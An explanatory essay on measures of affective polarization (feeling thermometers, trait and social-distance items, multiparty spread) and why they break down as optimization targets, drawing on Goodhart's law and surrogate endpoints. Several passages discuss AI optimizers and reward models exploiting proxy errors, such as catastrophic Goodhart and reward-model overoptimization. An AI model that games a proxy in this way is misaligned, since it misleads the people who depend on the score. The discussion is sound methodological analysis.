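# Which measures of depolarization survive being used as an optimization target

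## What is depolarization, and why would anyone optimize for it?

Depolarization is a reduction in the hostility between political camps. Much of the research on it comes from the United States, where the camps are Democrats and Republicans, and relies heavily on surveys of how coldly people rate the other party, what they believe about its supporters, and how they would feel about having one in the family. Political scientists first used such measures to describe a trend, but other people now use them as goals. Researchers hold contests to find the message that lowers dislike the most, some have reordered social media feeds to try to shift it, and AI developers train systems to write statements that both sides of a dispute will endorse. A measure that describes hostility well may still make a poor goal, because the score may improve without any change in the hostility.

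### Dislike and disagreement

For a long time, "polarization" in political science nearly always meant how far apart people or parties were on policy. Scholars analysed votes in Congress, compared party platforms and argued over whether ordinary voters were moving apart too. Some held that voters' views had grown more extreme. Others replied that most Americans remained near the centre and had only sorted themselves more neatly into a liberal party and a conservative one.

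Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, asked instead whether supporters of the two parties dislike each other. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans' ratings of their own party had stayed at around 70 for three decades. Their ratings of the other party fell by about 15 points between 1988 and 2008, to just above 30. Answers to a question about marriage changed even more. In 1960, 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said they would be displeased if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. In 2010, 49% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said they would be somewhat or very unhappy about it. The question's wording had changed, and online surveys had replaced face-to-face interviews, so the real rise may be somewhat smaller.

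Some dislike of the opposing party surely rests on policy, but policy disagreement does not explain much of the growth in that dislike. Iyengar and colleagues found only a modest association between people's views on economic policy and their feelings about the other party, and it barely strengthened between 1988 and 2004. Ratings of "liberals" and "conservatives" as groups also held roughly steady while ratings of the opposing party fell. Iyengar and colleagues pointed to negative campaigning as a likelier cause.

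Affective polarization is the tendency to like one's own political camp and dislike the opposing one, as distinct from disagreement over policy. The wording comes from Iyengar and Westwood (2015), *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*. Partisan animosity is the part of affective polarization that consists of disliking the other party's supporters. The distinction matters because a person can score as less polarized just by liking their own side less, even if their animosity stays the same.

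Campos and Federico (2025) argue in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* that researchers have measured affective polarization inconsistently because the measures arrived before a strong theory did. They note that the 2012 paper introduced the idea together with its most common measure, and that the formal definition followed three years later. This inconsistency is a bigger problem for anyone who wants software to maximize one of the measures than for researchers who only describe polarization, since the software will optimize whatever the survey item happens to measure.

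### What would count as an improvement

If dislike and disagreement are separate, a programme can reduce dislike without reducing disagreement. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this the explicit aim of his work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online. Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, took the goal of "conflict transformation" from professional peacebuilders. Unlike conflict resolution, which tries to end a conflict, conflict transformation treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change and tries to alter how people conduct it. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Stray gave democracy as an example, because voters still disagree but have stopped "hitting each other with sticks". He also said that most people know from private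 life the difference between a bad argument, which leaves everybody hurt, and a good one, after which both parties understand where they differ and still respect each other.

In *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri distinguish constructive from destructive conflict. In constructive conflict, opponents fight over issues and recognize each other's dignity, whereas destructive conflict becomes a dispute between identities and can outlast whatever started it. They reject suppressing all conflict, which they call "authoritarian pacification", because people need conflict to win justice and hold the powerful to account. A feed with no politics might leave its users calmer, but it would fail by this standard.

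Real change, then, is a lasting change in how people regard or treat their opponents. By this definition, a Democrat who comes to think of Republicans as mostly decent people has changed, even if he still votes against every one of them, but a Democrat who moves to the centre on immigration and despises Republicans as much as before has not. The definition requires lasting change because effects can fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Democrats talk with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Straight afterwards, they rated Republicans more warmly than people who had chatted with a bot about cats and dogs, but most of the difference had gone within a week.

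Not everyone accepts that less hostility is an improvement. Tech Policy Press, in *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy*, objected that negative feelings are natural toward a group that wants to take away one's vote, and that strong animosity toward fascists is good. When Hendrix put a similar point to Stray, Stray agreed with most of it and answered that a democracy needs both justice and peace, because if people stop fighting while the underlying injustice remains, the fighting will start again. This seems right as an aim but is less helpful for measurement. A warmth rating measures how much a person dislikes the other side, not whether the dislike is warranted, so a system rewarded for warmth gains as much by talking a threatened minority out of justified alarm as by correcting a slander.

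### Five families of measure

Researchers measure relations between the camps in five main ways. Warmth ratings usually come from the feeling thermometer, a survey item on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The thermometer gap is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. Measures of belief record what people think the other side is like, for example how extreme its views are, and researchers can compare the answers with what its members report. To measure mutual understanding, researchers test whether people can state the other side's views accurately, or ask whether they feel the other side understands them. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how much of a $10 stake they hand to a stranger from the other party. To measure democratic attitudes, researchers ask whether people would support unfair elections, curbs on civil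 liberties or political violence when their own side stands to gain.

Only some of these five measure affective polarization directly. A person can hold a false belief about Republicans without disliking them. Willingness to bend election rules is dangerous regardless of how a person feels about the other party. Researchers study all five together because they suspect that one leads to another, but this needs to be tested.

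### Who optimizes

The reason for trying to lower partisan hostility is the harm it may cause. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) lists studies that link partisan animosity to poor mental health, avoidance of family and romantic relationships, discrimination at work and weak collective responses to crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Many scholars also see it as a threat to democracy, though the evidence for this is mixed.

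Anyone who sets out to lower polarization has to choose among possible means, which makes them an optimizer. An optimizer is any process, human or machine, that searches many options for the one with the best score. Voelkel and colleagues did this when they issued an open call and received 252 ideas from 419 people in 17 countries. With the help of 29 experts, they picked 25, ranging from short videos to a chatbot that corrected false beliefs, and tested them side by side on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three reduced partisan animosity, six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. Which intervention worked best depended on the outcome. A video of positive contact reduced animosity most, a correction of false beliefs about the other side's commitment to democracy reduced support for undemocratic practices most, and a correction of exaggerated ideas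 about division reduced support for violence most.

Social media platforms search on a much larger scale. Partnership on AI, in *Beyond Engagement*, described the usual design. The software predicts how likely a user is to click on an item, comment on it or keep watching, then combines these predictions into a weighted score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the feed. A platform can also predict how users would answer a survey question and include that in the score. Stray suggested adding measures of polarization, possibly including the feeling thermometer, to what the software optimizes. He meant this as a safeguard, because software that optimizes only for engagement may stir up conflict as a side effect and will keep doing so unless conflict lowers the score. In the abstract of the published version of *Designing recommender systems to depolarize*, he also warned that using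 any metric as a target may have harmful consequences. Field tests have since begun. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, for example, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reranked volunteers' feeds on three platforms.

AI developers can build the search into the system itself. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground for groups who disagree. Each member writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts a batch of candidate statements, 32 for example. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a simulated election among those predicted rankings picks the winner. The developers trained the reward model on rankings by real participants, so the system optimizes for predicted approval. Groups that used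 it ended up less divided on the issue they discussed. This finding is about policy disagreement and doesn't show whether the members liked one another any better. A developer who cared about liking could keep the method and change the reward, by collecting thermometer ratings after each conversation and training a chatbot toward the conversations that raise them.

Online news shows what can go wrong with such a choice. Designers of early news recommenders wanted to show people articles they would find valuable. Software cannot observe value, so the designers used clicks on headlines as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the outcome they cared about. Clicks are a fair sign of interest, but people also click on headlines that misrepresent the article, so software that selects for clicks promotes those headlines too. Clickbait, as Partnership on AI put it, "lives entirely in the difference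 between user value and user clicks". This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The equivalent for depolarization would be a message or chatbot that gets people to enter a higher number on the thermometer without changing anything else about them.

### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence on whether a score reflects real change comes from experiments in which researchers randomly choose who receives a treatment, such as a video or a conversation. The control group receives no treatment or a neutral substitute, such as the chat about cats and dogs, and its answers show what would have happened without the treatment. Because the groups were chosen at random, a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance.

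An effect size measures how large a difference is between groups. To compare results across different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores. In the experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, the control group averaged 68.1 on a 100-point scale of partisan animosity, with an SD of 20.5. The strongest treatment lowered animosity by 10.5 points, or about half an SD. The treatment that most reduced support for partisan violence lowered it by 2.8 points on a scale with an SD of 20.3, or about 0.14 SD.

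A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, by convention less than 5% of the time (written p < 0.05). A significant difference can still be small. With 9,386 participants, Stray and colleagues could detect a fall in affective polarization of just 0.03 SD. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that there was no effect. In the chatbot experiment that followed Democrats for a week, Lira Luttges and colleagues measured a gain in warmth of 0.46 SD straight after the conversation and 0.05 SD a week later (p = 0.16), which chance could easily produce. When they added data from an earlier, similar experiment, the gain after a week was 0.12 SD (p = 0.02), which is small but probably not zero.

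## How can a score improve when the thing it stands for does not?

Suppose a platform surveys Democrats in January and again in June, and their average thermometer rating of Republicans rises from 30 to 36. They may have come to like Republicans more. They may feel as they did before but picture different Republicans when they answer. They may picture the same people and feel the same about them, but report those feelings with a higher number. Or nobody may have changed, and the users with the coldest feelings may have stopped answering surveys. Only the change in attitudes is worth having, but the average is the same in all four cases.

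### Four explanations for a warmer average

People asked to rate "Republicans" may think of a senator or a neighbour, and they tend to like the neighbour better. In the *Who Do You Loathe Study*, Democrats rated ordinary Republicans 28% higher on average than Republican politicians, and Republicans rated ordinary Democrats 49% higher than Democratic politicians. A feed with fewer politicians in it could therefore raise the average rating just by bringing neighbours to mind. *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2022) argues that vague survey questions lead people to judge an inaccurate stereotype of the other party. A higher rating arguably reflects a real change if people give up that stereotype for good, but not if they think of neighbours only because the survey came straight after a video about them.

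Health researchers call changed reporting "response shift". *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rates a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, suffers a kidney stone, and then rates the same chronic pain at 5. The term comes from a 1979 study of training meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the training but described it as beneficial in interviews, according to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. The researchers suspected that participants had started to judge themselves by a stricter standard. They proposed asking people after the training to rate how dogmatic they had been before it, so that both ratings would use the same standard. This helps only if people accurately remember how dogmatic they were.

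Ratings on a feeling thermometer can also change without a change in feeling because respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find. This is called a demand effect. For example, respondents who have just watched a video about the decency of Republicans can easily guess that the researcher hopes they will rate Republicans more warmly.

A change in who answers can raise a score just as much. If half of 200 Democrats rate Republicans at 20 and half at 40, the average is 30. If 75 of those who answered 20 then stop responding, the average among the remaining 125 is 36. A platform that drove away its angriest users would likewise seem to have reduced hostility. Partnership on AI noted that some types of people are more likely than others to answer a platform's surveys, and that too many surveys make people less willing to answer the next one.

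Random assignment rules out outside causes such as an election or a scandal. But it doesn't separate these explanations, because the treatment itself can change whom people picture, how they use the scale and whether they finish the survey.

### Goodhart's law

Any of the four explanations can account for a higher score, and an optimizer will use whichever is easiest to bring about. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

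In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest score picks partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. If researchers test 25 videos and pick the one that raises the thermometer most, its lead will come partly from features that affect only the thermometer and partly from luck in who watched it. A larger sample reduces the luck but not the thermometer's own error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, though a researcher who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can lower the estimate of the winner's effect to account for it.

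Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. In ordinary conversations between a Democrat and a Republican, finding more to agree on may well go with greater respect afterwards. But a chatbot that plays a Republican and maximizes agreement will end up expressing no Republican opinions. The Democrat may enjoy talking to it, but will learn nothing about how to get on with actual Republicans. This failure is harder to foresee than noise because it doesn't show up in data from ordinary conversations.

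In the causal variant, the optimizer raises the measure without acting on whatever made it go together with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. For depolarization, suppose that people with close friends in the other party both like its supporters more and know better what they believe. A programme could drill users on the correct answers to a quiz about the other side's beliefs. This would raise their scores to the level of people with such friends without giving them any more friends in the other party.

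Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Suppose a platform promotes posts that its software predicts will make users warmer toward the other side. Campaign groups that want attention could start every attack with a sentence of praise for the other party's ordinary voters, if that raises the predicted warmth without making users any warmer. The platform's designers may be sincere, and their measure may have worked well until the campaigners learned of it. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials rely on a public statistic for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

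### The best of a thousand candidates

The loss from regressional Goodhart depends on the correlation between a message's effect on the score and its true effect on attitudes. Suppose an optimizer has many candidate messages, and across them both effects follow a normal distribution, with correlation r. If each effect is measured in SDs from its own average, a message with an effect of m on the score has an expected true effect of r × m.

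The best of 1,000 candidates drawn at random scores about 3.24 SD above average on the proxy. Its expected true effect is r × 3.24, or about 1.6 SD if r is 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger searches.

| Candidates tried | Winner's score (SD) | True effect if r = 0.8 | True effect if r = 0.5 | True effect if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
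| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 2.43 | 0.97 |

A better measure can replace a lot of searching. With r at 0.8, the highest-scoring of 25 candidates does almost as much real good as the highest-scoring of 1,000 with r at 0.5. Under these assumptions, more searching never hurts, even with a poor measure, but it widens the gap between the benefit the score indicates and the benefit people get.

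The gap between the measured gain and the true gain is wider when effects are in thermometer points instead of SDs. If the score is the true effect plus an independent error, the expected true share of the winning message's gain in points is r², not r, where r is the correlation between the score and the true effect. If r is 0.5 and the average message has no effect, a message that raises ratings by 8 points is expected to have changed attitudes by 2 points.

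*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this result to cases where the error is related to the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as the optimizer selects for higher scores, but the correlation between score and goal falls toward zero among the highest scorers. The measure can still be used to separate good candidates from bad ones, but it becomes nearly useless for ranking the best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign.

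### Rare, very large errors

More searching is harmless in the table because errors that follow a bell curve are almost never huge. Real errors may be huge more often. Suppose the true effects of candidate messages and the ordinary errors each have an SD of 2 thermometer points. Suppose also that one message in 500 contains a trick, such as a hint about which answer the researchers want, that adds 30 points to the score without changing anybody's mind.

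A search through 25 messages probably won't find one that uses the trick. A search through 1,000 finds one 86% of the time, and whenever it does, a message with the trick wins. With the larger search, the winner's average score gain rises from about 7 points to about 28, while its average true gain falls from about 2.6 points to about 1.3.

If all tricks were the same size, a larger search would eventually find many messages with the trick and could pick the most effective of those. But if there is always a bigger trick to find, a larger search keeps selecting for bigger tricks instead. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, so that a very large total usually comes from one extreme component. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error in the score is independent of the true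 value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to that of an average candidate as the required score rises. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value can grow indefinitely.

AI developers often try to prevent such failures by penalizing a model for straying far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can reach a very high average score with almost no penalty by producing outputs with enormous scores on rare occasions.

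How far this applies to depolarization is uncertain. A feeling thermometer stops at 100, so its errors can't grow without limit, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. They also tested two reward models, which predict human approval, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But the 30-point trick fits within the thermometer's scale, and it does damage even in a search of ordinary size.

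The assumption of independence is less plausible. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors violate it, and suspect that this explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true quality fell under heavy optimization. In their example, even light-tailed errors that average zero cancel the whole gain, because only mediocre messages have any error. The best messages get accurate scores, but mediocre messages with large positive errors score higher.

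The error in a score may be largest where the true effect is lowest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For example, a message that presents Republicans as harmless fools might do harm while raising the score, because Democrats might feel warmer toward people they pity but respect them less.

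### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has been basing decisions on proxies for longer. A trial can take years if researchers wait for patients to die or recover, so they often measure something that can be observed sooner, such as tumour growth instead of death from cancer. They call the substitute a surrogate endpoint.

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposes a strict test for a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the true outcome. The surrogate must capture any relationship between the treatment and that outcome, so once researchers know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction. Applied to the thermometer, the test would require that two people who both rate Republicans at 55 treat Republicans equally well, even if one has always felt that way and the other reached 55 after talking to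 a chatbot. If the second person treats Republicans worse, the rating has not captured the chatbot's full effect.

Few measures could meet this criterion, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to check, because researchers can assign the chatbot at random but can't assign the rating that people give afterwards. People with the same rating may therefore differ in other ways that affect how they behave.

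Drugs for irregular heartbeats showed the danger of assuming, without a test, that improving a measure improves the outcome it predicts. People with more of these beats were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs suppressed the beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on heart attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch reported, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

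*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The treatment may harm the outcome by a separate route. For example, a video that blames a corrupt elite for the country's divisions might warm Democrats to ordinary Republicans while persuading them that elections are rigged. Something else may also influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. Ratings might rise among Democrats who never mistreated a Republican, while the few who had mistreated one become angrier.

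Correlation across people is therefore weak evidence for a proxy. Suppose that people who rate the other party warmly also share more money with its supporters. They may do both because they are generous and like most people, in which case a video that raises their ratings need not make them share more. To find out, researchers need to test many treatments for their effects on both ratings and sharing, then check whether the treatments that raise ratings most also raise sharing most. The 200 treatment effects in the 2024 megastudy allow this kind of comparison between other outcomes.

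Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that medical statisticians now measure both kinds of association, one across individual patients and one across trials. They quote British guidance that "relying solely on patient-level association is not sufficient". The two associations can have opposite signs. For example, shoppers who click more on a site may also buy more, even though adding clickbait to the site raises clicks and lowers purchases.

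Comparing many experiments can make useless treatments seem to improve two outcomes at once. Suppose researchers test 100 useless videos, each on a different group of people, and measure ratings and sharing in the same participants. By chance, some treated groups will contain more generous people than their control groups, so those videos will seem to raise both outcomes. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding experiments doesn't remove this bias, and that only larger experiments or a statistical correction will. A simple remedy is to split each experiment's participants at random and estimate the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on sharing in the other.

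Correlation across people still has some value. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, applied the split to 262 online experiments and 69 candidate proxies for a slow business outcome. The proxies that correlated most strongly with the outcome across customers also tended to be those whose treatment effects tracked it best, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In an archive of that size, removing the shared chance error made the ranking of proxies worse. These were commercial measures, and Provenzano cautions that an association across customers doesn't show that changing one thing will change the other. For polarization researchers, such an association is best used to decide which measures to test first.

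### Optimizing gently

A flawed measure can still be useful if nobody optimizes it too hard. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites an evaluation at Netflix that covered 200 A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons between versions of a product. Predictions from the first 14 days were consistent with results after 63 days 95% of the time. When the predictions favoured launching a change, the later results agreed in 79% of cases. A proxy that is wrong about one in five of the launches it favours is still far better than guesswork, and it shortens each test by seven weeks. But the tests covered a limited number of versions, and the result doesn't show that the proxy would stay accurate if software generated thousands of versions to maximize it.

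*Embedded Agency* argues for restraint on the grounds that the measure and the goal are correlated across typical options, and optimizing too hard leads outside that range. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, called "Goldilocks' Law", in a formal model. Optimizing some imperfect objectives improves on the present state of affairs if the optimizer's abilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable optimizer of an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal.

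In the example of the 30-point trick, the optimizer could raise the average true gain from 1.3 points to about 2.4 by choosing at random from the 100 highest-scoring messages out of 1,000, instead of using the top scorer. About two of those 100 would contain the trick, so the optimizer would nearly always choose an honest message. The measured gain would be far smaller, which may make this method hard to defend to anyone who sees only the score.

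How hard a team can safely optimize a score depends on how common tricks are that raise it without reducing polarization, and the team can't learn this from the score. Researchers who compare 25 videos can watch them all and notice if one hints at the desired answer. A company that trains a chatbot on millions of conversations can't read them all, so it needs either a measure with fewer such tricks or a separate measure that the same tricks don't affect.

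## What do ratings of warmth toward the other party measure?

A company that wanted software to reduce partisan hostility would probably start with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. The question takes seconds to answer, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, has included versions of it since 1970. Researchers who study affective polarization usually ask for ratings of "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", or of "Democrats" and "Republicans".

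Most studies subtract people's rating of the other party from their rating of their own to get the thermometer gap. In ANES data, the average gap grew from 24 points in 1980 to 51 points in 2020 (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023, *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*). The gap widened mainly because people rated the other party more coldly. The share who gave it a 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

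### How the gap can shrink

The gap can narrow when either rating changes, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that dislike has eased, even though growing dislike widened it. The table shows several ways a Democrat's answers could change.

| | Rating of Democrats | Rating of Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Warmer toward Republicans | 80 | 26 | 54 |
| Cooler toward Democrats | 74 | 20 | 54 |
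| Cooler toward both | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Software rewarded for narrowing the gap between people's ratings of the two parties would get the same reward whether a Democrat cooled toward Democrats by 6 points or warmed to Republicans by 6 points. The reward would be largest for a Democrat who had cooled toward both parties. In their feed experiment, Stray and colleagues found that people did cool toward their own party.

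Using only the rating of the other party avoids this. Researchers subtract one rating from the other because some people give high numbers to everything. This matters less in an experiment, because random assignment puts similar numbers of generous raters in each group. The own-party rating is still worth recording, because a video that put people in a good mood might raise both ratings, and researchers couldn't tell that from the other-party rating alone.

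### Traits and in-laws

In trait ratings, respondents judge how well certain words describe the other party or its supporters. The words name good qualities, such as honesty, intelligence and patriotism, and bad ones, such as selfishness and hypocrisy. Some surveys use a seven-point scale between opposites, such as lazy and hardworking. In social-distance items, respondents report how comfortable they would be with a friend or neighbour from the other party, or how they would feel if their child married one of its supporters.

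Druckman and Levendusky (2019), in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?*, included thermometers, trait ratings, trust questions and social-distance items in the same survey. The answers were highly correlated, except for those on social distance. Similarly, Campos and Federico wrote 45 statements about the parties for a new scale and dropped the one about not wanting one's child to marry a supporter of the other party, because it was only weakly related to each of the three kinds of hostility they were trying to measure.

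The marriage question provided some of the most striking evidence that hostility had grown, but it may partly measure people's dread of political arguments at family dinners. Druckman and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings even to supporters of their own party when the survey said those supporters often talked about politics. A parent who would be unhappy about a Republican son-in-law may therefore be objecting partly to how much he would talk about politics.

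### Whom people picture

Druckman and Levendusky also tested whom people have in mind when they rate a party. They randomly varied whether the questions named a party's voters, its candidates and elected officials, or just the party. As in the *Who Do You Loathe Study*, people felt colder toward the other side's politicians than toward its voters, and their ratings of "the party" were no different from their ratings of its politicians. A thermometer that names only the party therefore seems to measure feelings about politicians.

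Asking people to rate voters solves only part of the problem. In 2019, Druckman and colleagues told all respondents that they would be rating ordinary people, but randomly varied the description of those people. Some respondents read that these people were moderate, others that they were liberal Democrats or conservative Republicans, and others read nothing about their ideology. The survey also described them as talking about politics rarely, occasionally or frequently, or didn't mention how often they did.

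Respondents gave an average of 32 degrees to opponents who were ideological and frequently talked about politics. They gave 47 to moderate opponents who talked about politics occasionally and 56 to those who rarely did. When the survey didn't describe the opponents, ratings were close to those for the ideological, talkative ones. When a separate group described the typical supporter of the other party, 49% chose someone who was ideological and frequently talked about politics. Only 14% of the partisans in the sample fit that description.

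Describing the Republicans being rated as people who "rarely" talk about politics raised thermometer ratings by 19 degrees compared with giving no information about political talk. The strongest of the 25 treatments tested by Voelkel and colleagues lowered animosity by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but changing the description had the larger effect. Ratings rose because respondents were rating a different kind of Republican, not because they had come to like any particular Republican more.

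A video about a Republican mechanic who never mentions politics could raise the ordinary thermometer rating in the same way. Researchers could check for this by also asking people to rate specific kinds of Republicans separately, such as moderates who occasionally talk about politics and conservatives who often do. If only the rating of "Republicans" in general rises, the video has probably changed whom people picture. If the ratings of the specific groups rise too, it has more likely changed how people feel about Republicans.

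### How the survey is run

*Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in the journal *Political Psychology*, warns that seemingly minor measurement choices can change results substantially. These include which people are rated and whether an interviewer asks the questions. Results can also depend on the political context, such as the balance of power between the parties, so a platform that just compares this year's average with last year's may mistake a change in politics for an effect of its feed.

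Tyler and Iyengar examined whether features of the ANES itself could explain the growth in the thermometer gap. One possibility was that people with strong party loyalties are more willing to complete a long political survey, and so might have become a larger share of respondents as the response rate fell from around 80% in 1964 to just under 50% in 2020. When they reweighted the data to match the share of strong partisans in the General Social Survey, which asks much less about politics, the increase in the gap from 1978 to 2020 shrank only from 30.9 points to 29.3.

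Another suspicion was that answering dozens of questions about parties and candidates just before the thermometer reminds people which side they are on and widens the gap between their party ratings. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half answered about 40 political questions and the rest answered questions about phones, food and leisure. Everyone then rated the parties. The political questions didn't widen the gap. Their estimated effect was a fall of 2.7 points, and a rise of more than about 3 points was unlikely.

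Whether people answered in person or online mattered more. The ANES used both methods in 2012 and 2016, and the gap was 8 to 9 points wider online. Tyler and Iyengar couldn't tell which method was more accurate, because people may tone down their hostility in front of an interviewer or exaggerate it online. After they adjusted for the switch to online surveys, the increase since 1980 was about 19 points instead of 27.

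The long-term growth in dislike is therefore real, though smaller than it appears in the raw figures. Changing the survey method can change the score about as much as a successful treatment does, which is a bigger problem for anyone optimizing the gap. If a platform replaced a private web form with questions from a friendly voice assistant, the gap might narrow because people answered the assistant more politely.

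### Difference, dislike and moral conviction

A single warmth rating also can't distinguish between kinds of hostility. Campos and Federico divide affective polarization into three parts. Othering is the belief that the two parties' supporters are fundamentally different. Aversion is the tendency to dislike and avoid opponents. Moralization is the belief that one's party identity reflects basic convictions about right and wrong.

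The Affective Polarization Scale measures othering, aversion and moralization with three statements each, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements tried out for othering included one about how hard it is for Democrats to relate to Republicans. One aversion statement was about being happy to attend a social gathering of mostly Republicans, and agreement counted as low aversion. For moralization, people rated whether being a Democrat was connected to their core moral beliefs. Republicans got the same statements with the parties swapped.

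In three surveys, othering correlated with both aversion and moralization at 0.50 to 0.60, but aversion and moralization correlated with each other at only about 0.25. Many people evidently see their party loyalty as a moral matter without wanting to avoid the other side. Anyone who shares Stray's aim of better conflict rather than less disagreement has little reason to change that view.

Adding the three parts into a single score can hide differences between them. In both surveys that measured political knowledge, people who knew more scored higher on moralization and lower on aversion. The relative strength of these opposing relationships differed between the surveys, so people who knew more scored lower on the full scale in one survey and higher in the other.

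An optimizer could exploit the same feature. Suppose a chatbot persuades Democrats that their party loyalty is mostly a habit inherited from their parents, and their answers to the three moralization statements fall by 3 points each. The average across all nine statements falls by 1 point, although their view of Republicans hasn't changed. Moralization may also be the wrong part to reduce. Campos and Federico found that aversion was the most consistent predictor of anti-democratic attitudes, while moralization sometimes went with stronger support for democratic norms.

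The thermometer gap doesn't isolate aversion either. With the other two parts held constant, people higher in aversion had a wider gap in two surveys, but in a third, with 1,346 participants, aversion was unrelated to the gap. A system that narrows the gap may therefore do little to reduce people's wish to avoid their opponents.

### Cold dislike and hot dislike

The thermometer measures the valence of people's feelings, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are. It doesn't measure arousal, meaning how calm or worked up people are, which varies separately. Kasper, Bakker and colleagues (2025) found this in *Beyond Valence*, using surveys of about 1,000 people in each of the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States.

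Suppose two Democrats both rate Republicans at 20 on a feeling thermometer, but one rarely thinks about them and the other gets furious when they are mentioned. Kasper and his co-authors found that adding a measure of arousal improved predictions of political engagement, ideological extremity and democratic attitudes, and that in many cases arousal was more strongly related to these outcomes than the usual measures were. Software rewarded for raising thermometer ratings would gain nothing by calming the furious Democrat without making him like Republicans more, and would lose nothing by making the indifferent one furious if she still answered 20.

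These correlations show that two people with the same rating can differ in a way that matters politically, but not that calming people would change how they act. The surveys also measured arousal with only a single question for each party.

### More than two parties

In most democracies there is no single opposing party to rate. Thirteen parties held seats in the Dutch parliament when researchers surveyed voters in late 2020 and early 2021. A common solution is to ask people to rate each party from 0 to 10 and calculate how far apart their ratings are, with more weight on larger parties:

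spread = √[ Σ vₚ × (xₚ − x̄)² ]

Here xₚ is a person's rating of party p, vₚ is that party's share of the vote, and x̄ is the person's average rating, weighted by vote share. Suppose three parties have 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote, and a supporter of the largest party rates them 9, 3 and 1. Her average is 5.6 and her spread is about 3.5. If she becomes disillusioned with her own party and lowers its rating from 9 to 6, the spread drops to about 2.0. By this measure, her affective polarization has fallen by more than 40%, even though she likes the other two parties no better.

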